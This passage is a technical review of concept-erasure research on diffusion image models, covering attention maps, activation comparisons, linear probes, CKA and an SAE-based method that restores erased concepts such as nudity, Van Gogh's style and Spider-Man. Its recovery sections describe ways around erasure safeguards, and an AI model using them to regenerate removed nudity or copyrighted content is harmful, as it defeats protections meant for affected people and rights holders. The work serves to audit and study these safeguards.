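Saha and colleagues also tracked the attention maps of adjectives. With a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, erasing "bench" moved the attention for "wooden" from the bench to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. In a CLIP-based evaluation, the original model gave the target's attribute to the other object in 35.0% of images, compared with 52.1% (UCE) to 61.1% (SPM) for the erased models. Attention weights add up to 1 across the words at each image position, not across positions for each word, so "wooden" could have lost its attention altogether when the bench disappeared instead of shifting to the bird. The target's disappearance doesn't fully explain the shift either, because in another example attention for "large" moved from a couch to a donut even though the erased model still drew the couch.

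### Which words' maps change most

Saha and colleagues chose in advance which words to examine. Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, instead search for the words whose prompts produce the largest differences between two models' maps. They run the original and erased models on the same prompt p from the same starting noise and compute

D(p) = (1/S) Σ_s Σ_ℓ ‖A_old(p, z_s) − A_new(p, z_s)‖₁

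The inner sum runs over the layers ℓ and the outer one over S samples of starting noise z_s. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of maps. An optimizer then searches for the word that makes D as large as possible when it fills the blank in a template such as "A photo of a ___". Laria and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of five templates for each erased concept, using only the first four denoising steps. They list the five words that came up most often.

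| Erased concept | Words found for ESD | Words found for SPM |
|---|---|---|
| Church | wolf, russian, reporter, future, beach | church, sermon, house, funeral, priest |
| Garbage | blond, blonde, baby, bag, tattoo | truck, opera, laundry, bus, musical |
| Parachute | child, text, conversation, words, daughter | wind, angel, fairy, comet, balloon |
| Van Gogh | child, text, words, friend, pair | painting, painter, poet, picasso, moon |

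The target's own name appears in only one of these eight lists, perhaps partly because a name like "Van Gogh" doesn't fit a one-word blank. Still, the lists suggest that an edit meant for one word can change the maps for many others.

Laria and colleagues conclude that the affected words depend on the erased concept. The SPM lists support this well, since most of their words have some connection to the target. "Garbage" is probably short for "garbage truck", a standard test class in this literature, so "truck" and "bus", which Laria and colleagues describe as surprising side effects of erasing "garbage", would be close neighbors of the target. The ESD lists support the conclusion much less. Few of their words relate to the target, and the lists for "parachute" and "Van Gogh" share three words. At least some of the changes seem to come from the method, regardless of the target.

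Laria and colleagues generated 100 images per word from each model to check whether the pictures changed along with the maps. They measured the similarity between the CLIP vectors of matching images, where 1 means identical. With SPM, average similarity was 0.88 for the words with the largest map differences and 0.96 for those with the smallest. With ESD, the figures were 0.72 and 0.79, so even the words with the smallest map differences gave noticeably different pictures. When prompted with "seal", one ESD model generated the outside of a house instead of the animal.

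Damage to other concepts also appears in a test that doesn't use maps. The model generates 240 images per class, and the average CLIP vector of each class is used to classify test images. If the model draws a class poorly, the average represents that class poorly and accuracy on it falls. After SPM had erased nudity, accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class fell by 18.9 percentage points, although a standard measure of overall image quality barely changed.

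DriftScope is a useful form of model diffing, but it doesn't show whether the target is still there. D measures the size of a difference, not its direction, so a map that moved from a cat to a dog could score the same as one that dissolved into the background. The score also sums over the maps of every word in the prompt, so a large score for "priest" might come mostly from the map for "photo".

### The target's map before and after an edit

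The most direct evidence would be the cross-attention maps for the erased concept's name in the original and erased models, shown with the images each generated. Such comparisons are rare, and most consist of a few illustrated examples.

One of the clearest examples is in an appendix to *SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method trains a model to respond to the target's name, here "gas pump", as the original model responds to a substitute, here "garbage truck". *SPARE* averages the maps for "gas pump" over all attention heads, all denoising steps and the five cross-attention layers that work on a 16 × 16 grid. Attention for these words fell on the gas pump in the original model's picture, but on the garbage truck in the erased model's. It moved onto the truck gradually during training.

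The erased model's attention map for the words "gas pump" has a sharp outline, but the picture shows that the outline belongs to a truck. Someone who saw only the map might conclude that the model still represents gas pumps. This one example is consistent with the concentrated maps that Saha and colleagues found after successful erasure.

Mola and colleagues infer that cross-attention is the main cause of the model's new behavior, because the maps already differed at the first denoising step, before the latent contained any recognizable object. Both models start from the same noise, so differences between the pictures can't explain this. But a change in one layer's output alters the next layer's queries within the same step, so maps averaged over five layers can't isolate the effect of the keys. Mola and colleagues also conclude that the edit rewrote what the words mean to the model instead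 of merely suppressing the old concept. The maps support this for the words "gas pump," but they don't show whether the network could still draw a gas pump from some other input.

FLUX, a newer and large transformer model, has no separate cross-attention layers, so its attention maps must be measured differently. It joins the text tokens and image positions into one sequence, and each can attend to all the others. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *EraseAnything++* that the column of attention weights for a word can still serve as its map. They tried erasing a concept by setting this column to zero. That worked for simple prompts, but a misspelling such as "soccerrs" brought the concept back, because the text encoder split it into different tokens. The model could still draw the concept because zeroing a column doesn't change the model's parameters.

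*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows an example from FLUX in which the map for "soccer" highlights the right part of the image in the original model and is suppressed after erasure. This looks like the opposite of the gas pump result, where the map stayed strong and moved to a new object. The difference may come from the training objective. Fan and colleagues add the target's column of attention weights to the training loss, so their method weakens the map by design, as MACE does. SPARE has no such penalty and trains only on the noise estimate, so the word's map can still highlight the substitute.

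No before-and-after attention maps of an erased concept seem to exist for Stable Diffusion 3, which also joins text and image tokens. Laria and colleagues tested version 3.5, but only with models fine-tuned to add a concept.

### A control for telling the target from its substitute

An erased model usually generates images without the target, so the attention map for the target's word can only highlight a substitute or the background. A better test would give the original and erased models the same latent, made by adding noise to a picture that contains the target. If the erased model's map for "cat" outlined the cat, this would be evidence that the model still matches the word to cats.

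A picture of a cat alone would not be enough, because if UCE has given "cat" the key of "dog", the map for "cat" may still highlight the cat as the most doglike thing in view. The picture should therefore contain both animals, with a separate outline for each. The original model's maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same latent would show how well its attention separates the two animals, and the map for an unrelated word such as "chair" would show how much attention any word gives to the main objects. A complete redirection should move the map for "cat" to the dog, while a value-only edit should leave it on the cat in the first cross-attention layer, at least if nothing before that layer has changed. After a value-only edit, the word might contribute nothing catlike even though its map is accurate.

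Lu and colleagues already use noisy pictures with outlined objects to train MACE, but not to test it. The closest thing to the missing test is a defense in *M-ErasureBench*. The benchmark runs the denoising process backward on pictures of the target to obtain noise from which a model can rebuild them. About a fifth of the way through generating an image from this noise, the defense uses the maps for the target's name to find positions with high weights, replaces those positions with fresh noise, and lets the erased model continue. With an empty prompt, this reduced recovery of the target from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

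Those figures are for noise obtained with the erased model. With noise from the original model, the defense reduced UCE's recovery by almost the same amount, from 95.2% to 54.7%. According to the appendix, the maps came from the erased model in the first case and from the original model in the second. If that is right, UCE's map for the erased word located the object about as well as the original model's map did. But the main text describes taking the maps from the original model, which would explain the similar results just as well.

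Even if the maps came from the erased model, they may have marked the picture's main object rather than the target specifically. Replacing part of a latent with noise could also remove an object even if the region is placed imprecisely, especially if the region is large. Repeating the procedure with randomly placed regions of the same size would show how much of the reduction depends on the map.

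## What intermediate activations show after erasure

An attention map covers one word in one type of layer. Activations are available at every layer, including those that never receive the text directly, so they might show more of what an edit leaves behind. But they raise the same problem as the maps: after the first denoising step, the original and erased models work on different latents.

### Separate paths or matched inputs

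Researchers can compare activations in the original and erased models in two ways. They can record activations while each model generates its own image from the same prompt and starting noise. Or they can give both models the same latent, step number and text vectors, and compare their activations for that one step.

A toy example in which latents and activations are single numbers shows how much the choice matters. At each step, the network adds a text signal to the latent, and the sum is both the activation and the next latent. The signal for "cat" is 1 in the original model and 0.9 in the erased model, and both start from a latent of 0. The activations are 1 and 0.9 at the first step and 10 and 9 at the tenth, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 1 even though the edit lowers the signal by the same 0.1 at every step. If both models instead receive the original model's latent of 9 at the tenth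 step, the activations are 10 and 9.9. The edit therefore directly causes 0.1 of the gap at the tenth step, and the other 0.9 is drift accumulated over the first nine steps.

Running each model along its own denoising path shows what happens in normal use. Giving both models the same inputs isolates the effect of the edited weights, but the result depends on which model's run the latents come from. Late in the original model's run on "cat", the latent already contains most of a cat, which an erased model would rarely produce. A latent from the erased model's run may contain no cat for either model to respond to. As with the attention maps, a change in one layer also affects later layers within the same step.

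Shi and colleagues made both comparisons after UCE had erased "cat". At each of three layers, they listed the ten SAE features whose concept contrast was strong in the original model and weak in the erased one. The lists from the two comparisons had only two, two and four features in common. However, the features chosen from separate paths also weakened with matched inputs, keeping a median of 3% to 13% of their original contrast. Drift therefore can't explain the weakening, although it strongly influences which features appear to weaken most.

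### Van Gogh at the bottleneck

In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) let each model follow its own denoising path. They used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style. They recorded activations at the bottleneck and in the last downsampling block before it, a region where earlier research had found that activations reflect the meaning of an image. At each denoising step, they measured how far these activations were from the original model's activations for "a painting in the style of van gogh".

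Three other runs of the original model served as reference points for these distances. One used a similar prompt, "a painting of starry night by van gogh", and another used an unrelated one, "a photorealistic image of a sports car". The third used a different seed, the number that determines the starting noise. All the other runs shared one seed.

When prompted for a Van Gogh painting, the models with his style erased stayed fairly close to the original model's path. Beerens and colleagues then used prompts that brought the style back. Over 20 successful prompts, the paths were on average about as far from the original's as the path for the sports car, yet they produced pictures in Van Gogh's style. Beerens and colleagues infer that erasure leaves the information in the U-Net and changes how the network responds to text.

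The pictures support this inference better than the paths do. Activations were close to the original model's when the style was suppressed and far from them when the style returned, so distance at these two layers is a poor indicator of whether a model is generating an image in Van Gogh's style.

A simpler explanation for the closeness is that even a model with no trace of Van Gogh left could respond to "a painting in the style of" by starting a painting, and the shared noise would favor a similar composition. The seed alone can't explain the closeness, because the sports car run used the same seed. But the sports car prompt changes the subject and medium as well as the style, and the "starry night" prompt still names Van Gogh.

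A better baseline would be the original model's path for "a painting", or for a painting by someone else, from the same noise. If that path were as close as those of the erased models, the closeness would not be evidence of anything specific to Van Gogh. Redirection should produce roughly this result, at least when the anchor is paintings in general, as in the method of Kumari and colleagues.

The recovery result lacks a similar control. The successful prompts had little in common with the target prompt, so their unusual wording alone might explain the distance. Running them through the original model would show how much of the distance comes from the wording. AdvUnlearn, one of the methods in the study, offers another check. It changes only the text encoder, so a distant path there could not result from changes to the U-Net.

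Van Gogh's style had not disappeared equally from all the models, either. Beerens and colleagues had a classifier label 500 images from each model, choosing among 50 painters:

| Erasure method | Van Gogh's style with the target prompt | With recovery prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.8% | 33.0% |
| ESD | 3.4% | 64.0% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 17.6% | 76.8% |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.2% | 94.0% |
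| SPM | 45.4% | 95.6% |
| UCE | 52.8% | 97.6% |

For SPM and UCE, paths close to the original model's often still produced images in Van Gogh's style. The methods also rank in the same order in both columns. Some of the recovery may therefore reflect incomplete erasure rather than knowledge hidden behind a successful edit.

The study examined only one style, and the bottleneck may be a poor place to look for it. Brushwork is fine detail, which can bypass the bottleneck's coarse grid through the skip connections, so two models could have similar bottleneck activations and still produce very different brushwork.

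### How much of an activation belongs to the target

The closeness may also arise because a target concept accounts for only a small part of an activation. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from this idea, describing activations as mostly generic content with only a "minimal component" representing the target. The method does not change the model's weights. During image generation, it replaces selected parts of the activations in the feed-forward layers, which process each image position separately, with averages from a harmless prompt. It selects these parts by using the activations and the layer's weights to score their importance for the target prompt and the harmless prompt.

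Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence of the target's share of the activations by replacing larger or smaller parts of them. When the target was nudity, their standard setting left a detection rate of 1.9% and kept image quality about the same. Replacing everything in these layers brought detections to zero, but the distance between generated and real photographs rose from 17.00 to 84.57. Replacing a limited part of the activations was therefore enough to suppress the target.

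The detection rate depended heavily on which activations Sun and colleagues replaced. When they replaced the same amount but selected it by relative difference in activation alone, the rate was 16.59%. The locations where activations differ most between two prompts are apparently not always the ones that put the target in the image.

A small component may still be hard to separate from the rest. After Sun and colleagues erased several kinds of harmful content at once, the model almost stopped generating people. They suggest that the method replaced a larger share of the activations with each added target, until it damaged human figures in general.

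Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, found a similar overlap with CASE, a closed-form method that they first called PURE. They record the original model's cross-attention outputs for six prompts that name the target, and find a set of directions that captures 95% of the variation in them. They do the same for concepts they want to protect, then multiply the key and value matrices by

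E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

Here I is the identity matrix, P_F projects a vector onto the target's directions, and P_R projects it onto the protected ones. A vector made up entirely of protected directions passes through unchanged. Without protected concepts, the formula reduces to I − P_F, which removes everything along the target's directions. This version suppressed the target almost completely but also badly damaged related concepts, so those directions must also carry a lot of information used to generate other concepts.

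*RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with methods that steer activations away from a target. These methods can remove the part of the steering direction that overlaps with other concepts, but removing all of the overlap can weaken the erasure, evidently because the shared part also helps to produce the target.

How much a concept's activations overlap with those of related concepts varies by concept and denoising step. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) recorded a cross-attention output at the bottleneck of the original model for 50 prompts per concept. They counted a target concept's activation as overlapping if an activation from a related concept was at least as close to it as the target's own activations typically are to each other. Halfway through generation, 89% of the activations for "dog" overlapped with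 those of related concepts, as did 77% for "cat" and 27% for "castle". The overlap for "castle" was higher earlier in generation, at 77% at step 10 of 50.

These figures probably overstate how hard it is to separate concepts. The related concepts for "dog" include puppies and labradors, which are dogs. For "horse", the word "mare" alone produced an overlap of 78%. The prompts also used the same scenes, so a horse in a field may be closer to a donkey in the same field than to a horse in a stable. One direction in the activations could still distinguish horses from donkeys in every scene.

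### Distance and similarity after an edit

Wang and colleagues also measured how far activations moved after they erased "horse" with TRUST, a method that fine-tunes the neurons most associated with the target concept. Activations moved by an average distance of 15.82 for the target, 8.82 for related concepts, and 3.10 for unrelated controls. A perfect relabeling of "horse" would not have moved the activations for related concepts, so the edit must have changed computations that they share with the target.

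Like the DriftScope score for attention maps, these distances measure the size of a change but not its direction. If each model followed its own path to the middle of the run, the distances also include drift between those paths.

*Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a small course project by Ellement at the University of Toronto, examines the direction of the change. In one layer, the cosine similarity between the directions for "cat" and "dog" was 0.83 after ESD had erased "cat", compared with 0.68 in a baseline model with Van Gogh erased. This would fit a model that treats cats more like other animals, but the similarity of "lion" and "tiger" was also higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.94. The evidence is preliminary at best. The baseline was not the original model, Ellement trained a separate SAE for each model, so their features need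 not correspond, and images rebuilt through the SAE were incoherent.

For comparing whole layers, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). They run both models on the same inputs and put the activations in matrices X and Y, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Identical activations score 1. No layer-by-layer CKA study of an erased diffusion U-Net seems to have appeared.

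A study that compares activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA) could easily miss the loss of a concept. Suppose activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, and the one that represents the target accounts for only 1% of the variance. If an edit removes that direction completely and leaves the other unchanged, CKA is still 99/√(99² + 1²), or about 0.99995. Even if the target accounted for 10% of the variance, the score would be 0.994. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) similarly cautions that CKA measures overall similarity, not whether all the information survives.

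High similarity scores can be misleading, as results from other kinds of networks show. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of image classifiers, even a model that had undergone no unlearning scored about 0.9 in its first three layers against a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that early layers stayed very similar across original, unlearned and retrained models. High similarity in the early layers of an erased U-Net would therefore be weak evidence about what remains of the target concept.

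In later layers, too, behavior can change far more than the activations do. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) describes an experiment with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Training it to refuse harmful text cut the success rate of harmful visual prompts from 86% to 1%. The CKA for those visual inputs was 0.95, so a small change in the right place was apparently enough to cause the drop.

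### What a linear probe could show

A linear probe is a narrower test than CKA. It measures whether an erased model's activations still indicate that the prompt was for a cat. No published study seems to have trained linear probes on the activations of an erased diffusion U-Net. Lu and colleagues use the word "probe" for other tests, such as having the erased model finish an image that the original model started.

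The closest work, by Moon and colleagues, probes the original model. For each of nine targets (styles, characters and celebrities), they trained a linear classifier on activations from six prompts naming the target and 54 naming similar concepts. These classifiers recognized 64.3% of new, more varied prompts for their targets, compared with 12.0% for classifiers trained on text embeddings. This suggests that activations make a target easier to recognize across different wordings, but the comparison also needs the rate of false alarms, because a classifier that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

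A researcher would probe an erased model by training a classifier to distinguish "cat" from "dog" using the activations at one layer. This should be easy after ESD-u, which leaves the text signal unchanged. If UCE has redirected one word exactly to the other, any remaining difference must come from other tokens that contain information about the two words.

If the two prompts followed separate denoising paths, the probe's result would be hard to interpret. When the erased model draws an empty room for "cat" and a dog for "dog", a probe can succeed by detecting the dog, without using information about cats. Giving the model the same latents with both prompts prevents this. Several denoising steps are also necessary, because a single step can miss most of the signal. When Moon and colleagues built their edit from a run with one denoising step, the target still appeared in 74.1% of images, compared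 with 13.9% for ten steps.

A probe also needs control labels, because it can find differences that have little to do with the concept. With 1,280 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can usually separate 200 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Testing on new scenes exposes this memorization, but the probe can still succeed by recognizing individual words. Suppose a researcher assigns 40 everyday nouns to two arbitrary groups, trains a probe on some scenes, and tests it on the same nouns in new scenes. If the probe scores 95%, the activations contain enough information to identify individual words, so the same score on "cat" versus "dog" shows little more than that the prompts contained different words.

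The same test on the original model would give a baseline. If accuracy fell from 98% to 60% after the edit but did not change for unrelated pairs such as "chair" and "table", that would be good evidence that the edit had weakened this particular distinction. Probes trained on the text vectors alone, and on activations from a U-Net with random weights, would show how much the U-Net's training adds to what is already in the input.

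Even if a linear classifier scored at chance, information about the concept might remain in another layer, at a few image positions that averaging hides, or in a form the classifier can't detect.

A high probe score also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose a layer's activation is (3, 0.1) for "cat" and (3, −0.1) for "dog". A probe can distinguish the two words perfectly using the second number. But if the next layer multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by 0, it computes 3 in both cases, so the difference doesn't affect the image.

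## Restoring a concept by adding back its missing features

Researchers can test whether later layers would still use a signal for the target concept by adding one to the erased model's activations and examining the resulting image. Shi and colleagues' method, SAE-Audit, looks for features that distinguish the target concept in the original model but not in the erased one, then adds them back while the erased model generates an image. If the target is a cat and one appears, the layers after the addition can still turn these features into a picture of a cat.

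Earlier work had shown that SAE features affect what a diffusion model draws. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues ran SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, on a prompt for a pig and the same prompt for a bunny. They added some of the pig's features to the bunny's run and subtracted some of the bunny's own. The picture mixed the two animals. The prompt still said "bunny", so the piglike traits came from the added features.

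### Prompt pairs and a check on the edit

Shi and colleagues erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4: four objects (cat, bicycle, truck and fire hydrant), four painters' styles (Van Gogh, Monet, Seurat and Kirchner), four copyrighted characters and logos (Pikachu, the ASICS logo, Stormtrooper and Spider-Man) and nudity. They erased each concept separately with six methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure), giving 78 concept-method pairs. SDErasure is a recent method that changed only cross-attention in these tests.

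Each concept had 20 matched prompt pairs, such as "a cat in heavy rain on an empty street" and the same prompt with "dog" in place of "cat". For a style, the second prompt described a traditional realist painting of the same subject. Ten seeds per pair gave 200 cases per concept. The prompts covered five types of scene. Three were used to find the features, one to set the strength of the intervention, and one for the final test.

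A case counts only if the original model draws the target for the first prompt but not the second, and the erased model doesn't draw it for the first. Without this check, a cat that the edit had failed to remove could be counted as a recovery. Such failures made up 21% of the 15,600 cases. Eleven pairs, seven of them with SPEED, had too few valid cases, which left 67 pairs to test. The final tests used 16 to 40 cases per pair.

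### Finding features that weakened

SAE-Audit adds features at three of the U-Net's 38 available blocks. Shi and colleagues ran the whole test twice, choosing the blocks by a different rule each time. Both rules start from the size of the average concept contrast in the original model's activations. The consistency rule divides that size by how much the contrast varies between cases, and the relative-size rule divides it by the usual size of the activations for the second prompt.

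They then trained an SAE for each chosen block, using activations from the original model only, and applied it unchanged to both models. A given feature therefore means the same direction in the original and erased models, and the edit has no influence on which features exist. Each feature gets two scores:

A = |μ_old| / σ_old

R = μ_new / μ_old, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here μ_old is the feature's average concept contrast in the original model, σ_old is the standard deviation of that contrast across cases, and μ_new is the average contrast in the erased model. A is high for a feature that reliably responds to the difference between the two prompts. R is the share of the contrast that remains after erasure.

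The table shows an invented feature in four scenes.

| Scene | Original model: "cat", "dog" | Contrast | Erased model: "cat", "dog" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 5, 3 | 2 | 3.5, 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Rain | 6, 2 | 4 | 2.1, 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Portrait | 4, 2 | 2 | 2.4, 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Sofa | 7, 3 | 4 | 3.2, 3.0 | 0.2 |

In the original model the contrast averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so A = 3. In the erased model it averages 0.3, so R = 0.1. The feature is still active for "cat" in the erased model, at 2.8 on average, but it is almost as active for "dog". A low R therefore means that a feature no longer distinguishes the two prompts, though it may still be active.

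Shi and colleagues rank features by A(1 − R) and keep the top ten at each block. This feature scores 2.7, while one with the same A that kept 90% of its contrast would score 0.3.

### Adding the features back

Shi and colleagues scale each of the 30 chosen features in proportion to its average contrast in the original model, which is 3 for the invented feature. They combine the scaled features at each block into one direction, multiply it by a strength, and add the result to the erased model's activations. The addition is the same for every prompt, image position and denoising step. They don't change the model's weights or the prompt.

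They chose the strength for each pair from seven values between 0.5 and 32, using scenes outside the final test. Of the 72 tests analyzed, 51 used a strength of 16 or 32. At 32, the invented feature would rise by 96, compared with a rise of 3 from the word "cat" in the original model. The real excess is probably smaller, because a feature that responds only where the cat is has a low average over the whole image. Still, adding a cat signal to every position is very different from what the original model does for a cat in one corner of a street.

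Large additions like these can disrupt the network. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, studied methods that remove a concept by giving its SAE features large negative values. With one of them, 27.6% of activation values fell outside their original range, and an automated judge found visible artifacts in 57% of the images, compared with 2% for the unaltered model. SAE-Audit is gentler, partly because it keeps the part of the activation that the SAE can't reproduce. On average, 0.42% of activation values fell outside their usual range, compared with 0.22% when nothing was added. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the combination of values can be abnormal even when each value is in its normal range.

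As a control, they assigned the same 30 amounts to other, randomly chosen features and added them at the same strength. They counted a pair as recovered if the detector's rate of finding the target was at least 20 percentage points higher with the chosen features than with the random ones, and a paired statistical test also favored the chosen features.

### Which concepts came back

| Kind of concept | Pairs tested | Recovered, consistency rule | Recovered, relative-size rule | Recovered under either rule |
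|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 pairs, and styles and copyrighted concepts in 14 of 39. These totals are on the high side because they count the better of two attempts on the same test scenes. A single attempt recovered 22 or 37 of the 67 pairs, depending on the rule.

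Recovery also varied with the erasure method. The final test covered all 13 concepts only for ESD-x, UCE and ESD-u. Under either rule, eight concepts came back for ESD-x, nine for UCE and five for ESD-u. This roughly fits which layers each method changes. ESD-x and UCE keep the original convolution and self-attention layers, which can respond to the added features as they did before. ESD-u changes those layers, so it is more surprising that bicycles, trucks, Seurat's style, Stormtroopers and nudity came back.

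Shi and colleagues compared their features with other directions from the original model, each added to the erased model in the same way. One alternative came from *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), a method for blocking concepts during generation. SAeUron scores each feature by its share of all feature activation when the target is present, minus its share when the target is absent. The table shows success rates under the relative-size rule. The success rate is the average share of test images in which the detector found the target.

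| What was added | All pairs | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened features (SAE-Audit) | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Features with the highest SAeUron scores | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Features with the largest contrast | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| The whole average contrast, without an SAE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
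| Linear-probe direction | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Another concept's features | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random features | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The low rates for random features and for another concept's features show that not just any disturbance of this size brings the target back. The poor result for the linear-probe direction shows that a direction can detect a concept without being good at producing it. A probe gives the most weight to activation values that reliably differ between the two prompts, even if the difference is very small. Increasing those values needn't change the activation the way the word "cat" would.

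### Whether the features have to be missing ones

Another control supports the idea that recovery depends on restoring the features the edit weakened. Shi and colleagues instead added back features ranked by A × R, which favors those whose contrast survived erasure. Only three pairs recovered. Under the consistency rule, the average success rate was 0.04, compared with 0.22 for the weakened features.

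But many of the surviving contrasts may be unrelated to the target. Suppose a feature responds to dogs, with an activation of 0 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", so its contrast is −4. If UCE redirects "cat" to an empty prompt, the activation for "cat" stays near 0 and the contrast stays near −4, so R is close to 1. Because A ignores the sign of the contrast, it can also be high for this feature. Adding back the original contrast would make the picture less doglike but no more catlike. Some of the persisting features could therefore have failed to restore the concept because they represent a different animal.

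A later comparison also counts against the idea. For cats erased with UCE, Shi and colleagues tried five ways of choosing which features to add, at the same strength and on 48 new images each. The detector found a cat in 8 images with the weakened features, 1 with the highest A, 2 with the largest contrast, none with the persisting features, and 21 with the features selected by Cywiński and Deja's SAeUron score. That score uses activations from the original model only, so it doesn't account for what the edit weakened. Taking the edit into account clearly improved on ranking by A alone, but the best features were chosen without it. They may include many that UCE also weakened, but their success mainly shows that adding features that represent cats well in the original model is enough to produce a cat.

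### Why styles respond differently

SAE-Audit failed to restore most of the styles, and comparison with other directions suggests that the choice of features was partly responsible. It restored Seurat's style in all five pairs tested under the relative-size rule, but Van Gogh's, Monet's and Kirchner's in none of 14. Adding the whole average contrast, without an SAE, restored the style in nine of those 14. After ESD-u had erased Monet's style, for example, the success rate was 0.88 with the whole contrast and zero with the 30 features. The erased models could still respond to these styles, but the 30 features apparently didn't contain enough of them.

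The choice of blocks mattered too. For styles, the consistency rule always included a block at the start of the U-Net, and no style came back. The relative-size rule always included a late upsampling block, which Cywiński and Deja had found to work best for removing styles. In a different model, Surkov and colleagues also found that one block most affected style and color, while another most affected objects and details. However, changing the rule in SAE-Audit also changes the SAEs, the features and the strength, so the blocks may not explain the whole difference.

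In another check, Shi and colleagues replaced the erased model's activations at the chosen blocks with the original model's, computed at each step from the same latent. At the blocks chosen by the consistency rule, even this didn't restore Van Gogh's style after ESD-x had erased it. The same replacement restored cats with success rates of 0.89 after ESD-x and 0.92 after UCE. When SAE-Audit fails, it may therefore be because of where it intervenes. An early block feeds into many edited cross-attention layers, which could remove the style again.

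The effect also depends on when the features are added. In the analysis of 72 tests, adding them only in the first 25 of 50 denoising steps kept most of the effect, with an average success rate of 0.19 compared with 0.24 for all steps. Adding them only in the last 25 steps gave 0.09. For Seurat's style after ESD-x, the second half worked better, with a success rate of 0.88 compared with 0.06 for the first half. This makes sense if the early steps determine which objects are in the picture and where they are, while Seurat's dots are surface detail that can come later.

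### Textures that count as recoveries

The success rates depend on automatic detectors, which can mistake part of a concept for the whole. Bicycles had a success rate of 1.00 with all five methods tested under the relative-size rule, but repeated bicycle frames filled many of these images and crowded out the rest of the scene. The prompts included a person, whom a detector found in at least 99% of the original and erased models' images but in only 1% of these bicycle images. Shi and colleagues used CLIP to check whether images still resembled the erased model's version of the scene, and 31 of the 40 recovered pairs passed.

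The Seurat results are even more doubtful. The detector chose among 40 named artists and five generic labels. When Shi and colleagues added the label "a pointillist painting", the success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.19 for the model erased with ESD-x and from 0.78 to 0.22 for the one erased with UCE. The rate for the original model's images fell only from 0.88 to 0.75 in the first case and stayed at 0.89 in the second. The intervention had restored colored dots more than anything specific to Seurat.

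Monet's style may have the same problem. With the whole average contrast, the detector recognized Monet in 88% of the ESD-u model's images, but in only 47% of the original model's. An erased model is unlikely to be better at Monet than the original, so the intervention probably exaggerated the brushwork that the detector responds to. Shi and colleagues note that such images had the brushwork without the composition.

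The detectors also rejected many images that contained only fragments of a concept, such as cat fur without a cat or a Stormtrooper's helmet shape without its markings. Their scores rose but stayed below the threshold. Van Gogh's style sometimes came back as a nearly uniform orange field. These results suggest that adding a fixed direction everywhere in the image can restore a texture more easily than an arrangement of parts.

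### Cats on dog prompts

SAE-Audit is meant to make the model respond to the target's name again, but the added features can produce the target even when the prompt doesn't name it. Shi and colleagues added an early version of the direction for cats to the ESD-x model while it generated images for 40 prompts about dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of the images, compared with 3 when they added random features. Dogs still appeared in 20 images, compared with 35 with random features. On 40 prompts about trucks, cats appeared in 5 images.

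The direction therefore pushes the model toward generating a cat, whatever the prompt says. It resembles the pig features that Surkov and colleagues added while the model was generating a bunny. A cat in the output shows that the erased model responds to the direction, but not how much of the cat's appearance came from the direction itself.

*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. It moved the forgotten class's SAE features in the direction of their values in the original model, ten times as far as needed to match them. Most of the classifiers recognized the forgotten class again, but so did a network pretrained on a large image collection and then trained on CIFAR-10 without its bird pictures. That network's accuracy on birds rose from zero to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer.

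Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features that the network learned in pretraining. The added signal could also explain much of the result. A method that reset whole layers stayed at zero, so the test doesn't succeed on every network. SAE-Audit has no similar baseline, such as a U-Net trained without cats.

### New scenes, human judges and a newer model

Shi and colleagues call their main results exploratory because they made some choices after seeing test results. Early test results influenced how they calculated the amounts to add. They ran the relative-size rule, which produced most of the recoveries, on test scenes they had already inspected under the other rule. They also changed a threshold for Kirchner's style after the original check left too few valid cases.

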